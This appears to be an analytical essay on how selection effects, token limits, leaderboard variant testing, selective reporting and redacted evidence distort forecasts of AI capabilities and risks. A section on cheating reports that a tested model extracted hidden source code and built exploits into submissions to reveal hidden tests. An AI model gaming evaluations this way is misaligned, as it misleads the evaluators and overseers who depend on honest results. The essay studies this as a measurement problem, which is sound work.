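OpenAI's records show growth not much slower than METR's trend at 50% success, but hardly any at 80%. The curves are fitted to only two points, and the 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data. Still, Naam's evidence may mean that agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. A forecaster of AI research would need to decide whether ability on long tasks or reliability on short ones matters more.

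### When users choose the tasks

Records of real use don't rely on artificial tasks, but they include only the tasks that users chose to give the models. OpenAI has warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

The effect could be large, because OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. If staff delegated equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If four fifths of the tasks involved writing serving code, the same model would succeed at only 36%. Progress will therefore look too slow if staff delegate harder tasks as models improve, and too fast if they learn which tasks the agents do well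 and delegate only those.

METR had a similar problem in its human-uplift trials with developers. The developers submit tasks from their own work, and a random draw decides whether they may use AI on each one. In February 2026, METR reported that developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The random draw can't correct this, because it includes only the tasks that developers submit.

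Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take the same time without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. The developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the study, because they are the most tedious and the developer doesn't want to risk doing them by hand. On the remaining six, AI saves only about 8%. As AI becomes more useful, developers may withhold more tasks, so the measured benefit could fall even as the true benefit rises.

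### Benchmarks made of questions that models fail

Some benchmark designers deliberately choose questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-written questions, screened out those that leading models answered correctly. This selection leaves more room for scores to rise, but it also lowers the starting score and exaggerates later gains.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, a model always solves 400, never solves another 400, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200, so its true score is 50%. The benchmark's designers run the model once and discard every question it gets right. This leaves about 500 questions, including about 100 of the even-chance ones. The model got all of them wrong in that run, so its score on this set is zero. If the designers run the same model again, unchanged, it will solve about 50 of them and score about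 10%.

Now suppose its successor always solves the 200 uncertain questions and is otherwise the same. The score on the full pool rises from 50% to 60%, while the published benchmark score rises from 0% to 20%. Half of the benchmark gain comes from the screening. The forecaster could remove that half by running the old model on the benchmark again and using its new score, 10%, as the starting point. That would still not recover the old model's true level, which is 50% on the full pool.

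Screening can also distort comparisons between models. When questions are screened against one model, another model with the same true score but different strengths will solve some of the questions that the first never could, so it will look better.

### Limits on tokens and money

A model that reaches the token limit before finishing a task counts as failing, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens. Suppose a model could solve ten long tasks, the easiest with 1 million tokens, the next with 2 million, and so on up to 10 million. It would score 40% with a limit of 4 million and 80% with a limit of 8 million. Short tasks rarely come close to the limit, so the limit mainly removes successes on the long tasks that determine a frontier model's horizon. If newer models can make good use of longer runs and the limit stays the same, the measured trend will also be too flat.

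METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. How many tokens are enough depends partly on money. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. A test with a small budget would understate what those researchers can get from a model, but one with no limit could count a success that costs more than hiring a person.

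The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%.

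METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of about $2,500. It based this figure on an AI model's estimate and on interviews with two of the contest's most active contributors, who are probably faster than most engineers. If they are, the estimate understates the usual cost of human work and makes the AI models look less competitive. METR calls the figure very uncertain.

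### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Using its standard scaffold, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon differed greatly depending on how METR counted these runs.

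| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest, or more than four doublings. Counting the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do.

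Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, most of the discarded runs would otherwise have failed, and the estimated horizon is too long. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

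METR considers none of the three values robust. It believes that prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got different results from the same model. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable way to judge safety, but a forecaster can't count the conclusion as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

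## Which risks get tested?

METR's time horizons cover only technical work. A forecaster needs other tests to predict whether AI will help people make weapons, change voters' minds or discriminate against job applicants, and very few tests exist for some of these risks.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the evidence on emerging AI risks "uneven". They find solid evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They report persuasion experiments in which AI-written content changed people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. Each experiment measures an effect at one date, so a forecaster needs several comparable ones to see a trend. The evidence on jobs comes from the labour market, not tests of models. Early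 studies show no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Evidence on automating AI research is lopsided in another way, since it covers programming much better than research judgement.

### Social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much evaluators report about social harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published alongside new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them written entirely by outsiders. It scores reports from 0 to 3 in seven categories. A 0 means no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

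The table gives average scores for the developers' 186 release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

| Category | Released up to end of 2023 (65 models) | Released January 2024 to September 2025 (121 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Environmental costs | 0.97 | 0.49 |
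| Financial costs | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Privacy | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The average over all categories and both periods is 0.56. The study's headline figure for developers is 0.77, perhaps because it includes reports they published after release. Some of the decline could come from a change in which developers released models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

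Outside evaluators had a much higher average, 2.64, but it probably doesn't measure how much they cover. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies category by category, so almost every study they found had tested something in the category. A developer that didn't test for privacy got a zero for it, while an outsider who didn't was apparently left out of the average. The 2.64 is therefore evidence that outsiders describe their tests well, but very weak evidence of how many models they test. They mostly test for bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, and they favour American models, followed by Chinese ones.

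Outsiders also depend on developers for some of the facts. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (about 8%) mention the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders hardly cover the subject either. The study did not include job losses in this category because it excluded effects that depend on how people use a model. It also did not assess the quality of the reported tests.

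### Why some risks get more tests

Cost is part of the explanation. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues write in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that developers often see benchmarks as cheap and quick, and can run them throughout a model's development. Hacking suits benchmarks because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Bias depends much more on context, and one of the ten developer representatives Reuel and colleagues interviewed said there were no evaluations for it.

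But cost can't explain why environmental reporting fell by half, since developers had already shown they could do it. One interviewee said the environment had become a touchy subject, and another said their organisation downplayed bias because of the political climate. The second also said evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are.

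Companies' safety frameworks also affect which risks they test. A framework sets out what a company will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, so the company needs a test for that level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, while a minority cover large-scale discrimination. Several developers added sections in 2025, including on harmful manipulation, so tests of persuasion may become more common.

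Laws and funders can also influence which risks get tested. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be central to deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. That would give developers a reason to run tests relevant to the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology.

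Finally, evaluators sometimes test a risk but keep the details private. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that published details of chemical and biological tests could help someone misuse a model. These risks may therefore look less tested in the public record than they are.

### Cyber: a trend from repeated tests

The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. It repeatedly estimates models' time horizon on hacking tasks using METR's approach, but it focuses on an 80% success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

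In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

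Because the series included several models, AISI could check whether the trend depended on any one of them. Leaving out a single model put the pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals on a separate series and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two results are fairly close, but both groups use time horizons, so they could share any error in that method.

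Even this series is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but any fixed token limit probably understates the newest models' abilities the most.

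The tasks also cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. AISI has two larger simulations of attacks on company networks, but those networks are undefended. A forecaster can say a good deal about how fast models are improving at self-contained hacking tasks, but much less about when models will break into well-defended companies.

### Biology: one large laboratory trial

Evaluators often test models' knowledge of biology. AISI compares models' answers to biology and chemistry questions with those of experts, who score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Such scores don't show whether a model can help an untrained person do laboratory work.

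Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

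Only 4 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for about 31 completions in the AI group (40.4%) and 14 in the internet group (18.8%). With so few completions, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group would have needed 13 completions against the internet group's 5 for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

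Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A rough calculation from the same base rate suggests that a trial would need nearly 900 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks to get more out of the data. They estimated that AI access raises the chance of success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people succeed at a task without AI, the estimate implies 28% with it, and the interval runs from 15% to 52%. (The ratio of completion rates for the core sequence, 0.79, has an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The matching upper ends are a coincidence.)

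There were other signs of a benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, but that comparison would be biased if AI access affected who kept attending.

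The trial was still useful to forecasters. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that novices would have completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both predictions were too high, and knowledge tests alone would not have corrected them.

A single trial cannot show a trend, however, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. METR considers the need for skilled staff the main obstacle to such trials, since this one took four people more than a year. Each new trial also needs new participants, while evaluators can rerun a question set on every new model.

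Eight days after Hong and colleagues' paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI models outperformed experts as well as novices with only the internet. But the novices did these tasks on a computer. No laboratory trial of similar size with newer models appears to have been published, so the effect of 2026 models on novices' laboratory work is largely unmeasured.

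### "Not found" and "not tested"

A null result is evidence against an effect only to the extent that the test would have detected it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI access doubles the odds of completing some dangerous task, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. A test then finds no significant effect. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| What was done | Chance of missing a real doubling | Probability of a doubling afterwards |
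|---|---|---|
| Test with 90% power | 10% | 10% |
| Test with 36% power, as in the biology trial | 64% | 40% |
| No test | not applicable | 50% |

A summary could describe all three cases as "no evidence that AI helps", although the forecaster should come away with very different beliefs. (The calculation uses only whether the result was significant. The actual counts in the biology trial, with slightly fewer completions in the AI group, are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling.)

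Bengio and colleagues write that systematic studies of chatbots and mental health are lacking, and that there is no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue. Repeating only the second point makes an open question sound like a reassuring result. They also warn that a red team, a group that searches a model for dangerous behaviour, doesn't show that the risk is low by finding nothing, especially if the testers had limited access or resources.

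A risk can also drop out of a report because the report's scope has changed. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and environmental impacts, while the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other assessments. Their absence does not show that these problems have become smaller.

Summaries can also overstate a capability. When the UK government announced AISI's first trends report, it said AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. This may be true of individual tasks even if AI access doesn't help novices complete a whole sequence. But a forecaster who saw only the announcement would expect many more than 4 completions out of 77.

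## Which scores get published?

Developers often see a model's score before deciding whether to publish it. If they publish only their best results, forecasters see scores that are too high on average. A well-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena.

Visitors to the Arena type in a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

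**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))**

With a 10-point lead, a model wins about 51.4% of its battles. With a 100-point lead, it wins 64%.

### Private tests before Llama 4

Developers can test unreleased models on the Arena under codenames. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many each developer had tested. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to collect 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" They attributed a codenamed model to a developer if its answers consistently named that developer. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

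A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. For example, some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of Meta's 27 variants named Meta or its Llama models only one to four times each, while the other 20 did so at least eight times each. In its reply, the Arena contested several of the paper's claims but not this count.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about whether developers had fair access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Eight of the paper's 13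 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Testing 27 variants before a launch was unusual. By May 2025, Arena had hosted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, an average of less than one pre-release test per public model.

### How much does picking the best variant add?

Even if all 27 variants were equally good, luck in the voting would give them different scores, and the highest would overstate their true score, an effect called the winner's curse.

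Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing more variants. They drew each variant's true score from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and recorded the highest. They report that ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, but their appendix gives a gain of only 50 points for 20 variants. The first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second only about 27.

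In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena objected that the assumed spread determines the whole result, and that the simulation mixes real differences between models with luck. Both objections are right. As described, the simulation has no voting noise, so the 100 points measure the benefit of finding a better variant, not the winner's curse.

The size of the winner's curse can be calculated from the number of votes. If a model has n votes, all from evenly matched battles, the standard error of its score is

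**(400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347.4 / √n**

A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. On average, the highest score among N equally good variants exceeds their true score by about 0.56 standard errors for N = 2, 1.54 for N = 10, 2.0 for N = 27 and 2.25 for N = 50. The table shows the resulting inflation in points.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
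|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

These figures assume that votes are independent, that errors are normally distributed and unrelated between variants, and that the developer always publishes the highest score. Lopsided battles carry less information, so the standard error is about 15% larger if the stronger model wins 75% of the time. The exact number of variants matters much less than the number of votes. If the seven doubtful Meta variants belonged to someone else, the best score among the remaining 20 would still be inflated by about 12 points.

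Both sides' estimates of how much noise alone adds are close to these. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the Arena's simulation gave about 11 points. The appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7, because it uses an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. On any of these estimates, luck adds far less than 100 points.

If the leading developers went from testing one variant to testing 27 over a year, the leaderboard would overstate progress by up to 13 points.

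### Two live experiments

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

The Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error, 27 points for one and about 20 for the other, overlapped. If these are 95% intervals, they correspond to roughly 600 and 1,200 votes. Two identical models with that few votes would differ by about 14 points on average, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the crowded leaderboard, that gap still put the copies four places apart.

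In the other experiment, they submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. If the margins of error were as wide as for the identical copies, luck would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably preferred the higher-scoring variant, and Cohere could have gained most of those 38 points legitimately by releasing it.

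### When the variants really differ

The winner's curse matters less when the variants differ more in quality. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and publishes the highest score. The table shows how much of the expected gain over the average variant is real and how much is due to luck.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Total gain | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
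| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top variant usually wins because voters like it better, and only about 4 of its 42 extra points are due to chance.

The Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is reasonable if a forecaster wants to know how good the best available model is, but weaker if they want to know how fast models are improving, because the gain from searching among variants can't continue at the same rate. In this example, going from one variant to 27 really improves the released model by 38 points, but going from 27 to 50 adds only about 5 more.

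Comparisons between developers can also mislead when one can test more variants than another. A developer whose variants average 1200 can test 27, publish the top score of 1242, and rank above a competitor that submits a single model with a true score of 1220. The released model is better than the competitor's, with a true score of about 1238, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the first developer has the better training method.

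Finally, a variant that does better on the Arena may not be better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

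The Arena objected that an AI model had judged these answers, so the experiment can't show how much scores from human voters would rise. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that developers can tune a model to this kind of request without making it more knowledgeable, but weaker evidence of how many points the model would gain on the Arena.

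Llama 4 shows a more serious problem than the winner's curse, because the model scored on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had made available for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A forecaster who used that score for the downloadable model would have been wrong about that model, however many people voted. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one developer, which it does not name, tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

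### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The Arena did neither, but it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

Fresh votes remove the bias, but how quickly depends on whether the Arena discards the old votes or pools them with the new ones. Suppose the best of 27 variants enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and a score inflated by 13 points. If the Arena discards those votes, the new score is unbiased from the start. If it pools them with 2,000 fresh votes, the score is still inflated by about 8 points, and it takes 27,000 fresh votes to reduce this to about 1.

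The rules have since changed in several steps:

- LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, using the company's name at the time, introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. It also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July.
- By December 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* applied a "preliminary" label to any model that a developer had first tested anonymously, whatever the number of variants.
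- By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers who list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants and still sends the results only to them. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public one. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the top-scoring of 27 equally good variants would have a score inflated by about 22 points, so forecasters should leave preliminary scores out of a trend. The policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the old ones still count. It also mentions releasing only portions of the Arena's data,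 which may make the scores harder for outsiders to check.

The Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with developers. LMArena (2026) stated that it earns money from paid evaluations for AI labs and companies, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million to $100 million between its January funding round and June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. This interest makes independent checks more valuable, though it doesn't show that any score is wrong.

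### Launch tables

Developers usually announce a new model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of competitors. They decide which benchmarks to include, which competitors to show and how to run the tests.

Leaving out unfavourable benchmarks can make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose two models are equally strong overall, and the gap between them on each of 12 benchmarks varies randomly with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer publishes only the benchmarks its model wins, its table will have about six rows and show an average lead of 3.2 points. The other developer could publish the remaining rows and show a similar lead for its own model.

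DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag behind the American frontier was a quarter as long on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose as on CAISI's benchmarks. The two sets may measure different skills, so the difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid anything.

Composite scores don't fully solve this problem. The ECI adjusts for how hard each benchmark is, so a developer gains nothing by reporting only easy ones. But it can't correct for a developer reporting only the benchmarks where its model does better than its overall ability would suggest. Epoch AI partly avoids this bias by running some of the tests itself.

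Comparing a new model with weak or outdated competitors also makes its lead look larger. Leech and colleagues note that Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 at launch, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. They also cite a finding that 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats standard numerical solvers for partial differential equations used a weak comparison. An old competitor score exaggerates the gap between companies but doesn't change the new model's own score, so it has little effect on a trend in the best score.

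Favourable test settings are worse for a trend because they raise the new model's score. When Google launched Gemini, it tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by having it answer each question 32 times and grading the most common answer. Google compared the result with an OpenAI model's score from a prompt with five worked examples.

Majority voting can raise scores a lot. A model that gives the right answer to each question 60% of the time, and the same wrong answer the other 40%, would score 60% with one attempt per question but about 87% with a majority vote over 32 attempts. Real models gain less, because they get many questions right every time or wrong every time. Still, if developers use more attempts with each generation, some of the rise in scores comes from the extra attempts.

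Developers can also get a better score by repeating a test and publishing the best run. Leech and colleagues report that the highest and lowest of ten runs of the same model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, can differ by up to 10%. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, the best run is above the average by about half that difference.

The choice of test software also affects results. Meta's Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU in one evaluation program than in two others because of subtle differences in how the programs formatted the questions. In September 2026, Arena reported tests of 21 combinations of coding models and the software that runs them. The choice of software could change the cost significantly even where success rates were similar, so a table that gives only success rates can hide a large difference in cost.

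Researchers could adapt Reuel and colleagues' count of social-harm tests to measure how often developers drop capability benchmarks. They would record every benchmark that a developer reported for one model but not for the next, along with any reason the developer gave.

### What a missing benchmark tells us

A developer may leave out a benchmark because its model did badly. It may also have stopped using the benchmark because models now get nearly everything right or because researchers found faulty questions. Or the benchmark may cost too much to run, cover something the model isn't meant to do, or have come out too late for the model's launch.

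An omission is more suspicious when developers rarely leave out benchmarks for such ordinary reasons. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of scoring badly on a given benchmark, and developers omit 80% of bad scores.

| How often developers omit an acceptable score | Chance that a missing score is bad |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% |

With an ordinary omission rate of 30%, a missing score is twice as likely to be bad as a score picked at random, but it is still more likely to be acceptable than bad. If developers omit acceptable scores as often as bad ones, a missing score is no more likely to be bad than any other. If a developer never ran the test, it hasn't concealed a score, even if the result would have been bad.

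A missing benchmark score is more suspicious if the developer reported that benchmark for its previous model, still uses it in other publications and gives no reason for dropping it. A low score from an independent evaluator would strengthen the case. Proof would require evidence, such as an internal record, that the developer had the score and chose to withhold it. Statistical tests can sometimes detect missing low scores in a large body of results, but one launch table is usually too small for them.

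### Negative results

Researchers also leave whole studies unpublished, often because a new method did not work. Leech and colleagues point out that this can mislead a field even if every published paper is flawless. They blame a publication process in which researchers test their own methods and journals usually reject negative results.

Suppose a new way of prompting raises a model's score by 1 point, and many teams measure the gain with a standard error of 2 points. If they publish only gains that are statistically significant at the usual level, about 7% of the studies are published, and these report an average gain of 4.8 points. A forecaster who adds up the published gains from several such methods will greatly overestimate the gain from combining them. Larger studies reduce the problem because more of them can detect the true effect without a lucky result.

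The null result from the biology trial by Hong and colleagues could easily have gone unpublished. Forecasters would then have had less reason to doubt the experts' predictions, which were far too high.

Incentives can also favour negative results. A paper on a striking AI failure may attract more attention than one reporting expected performance. Leech and colleagues mention debunking papers that quietly used GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was stronger. A developer that finds no sign of a dangerous skill also has a good reason to publish, because the result supports its decision to release the model. A forecaster may therefore see too many successes in tests of useful skills and too many failures in tests of dangerous ones, even for the same model.

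## What do unreleased models and redacted evidence hide?

Developers also have test results for models that the public has never used. They may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and they never release some models, so forecasters who rely on public results see each advance late. If a developer improves by 15 points a year on an index like the ECI and holds every model back for three months, the public record is almost 4 points behind. If progress then speeds up to 29 points a year, the same delay puts the public record about 7 points behind.

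The most detailed outside look at this hidden progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Public results for the whole industry show no such speedup over the same period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

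### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their time added up to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The blog thezvi, which quotes METR's text at length, lists what Anthropic provided:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks
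- historical data on algorithmic efficiency and model strength
- figures on training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model
- headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code written
- staff surveys on how much AI helps each team
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

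Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to, so its findings depend on Anthropic's own records. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

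Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

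### What METR measured and what it judged

METR's headline conclusion and its benchmark result are close, but they rest on different evidence.

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | AECI growth in the Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI growth since October 2025, with those models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | the same growth under other analysis choices |
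| about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models |
| about 80% | METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration is due to AI |

According to Brinsa, the interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours writes that almost every version of the analysis gave a figure around 2. Both accounts can be right if only a few versions gave extreme results, but a forecaster should not treat 1.5 as the minimum.

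METR also based its overall judgement on the interviews and the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. Most of the team believed that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but some disagreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

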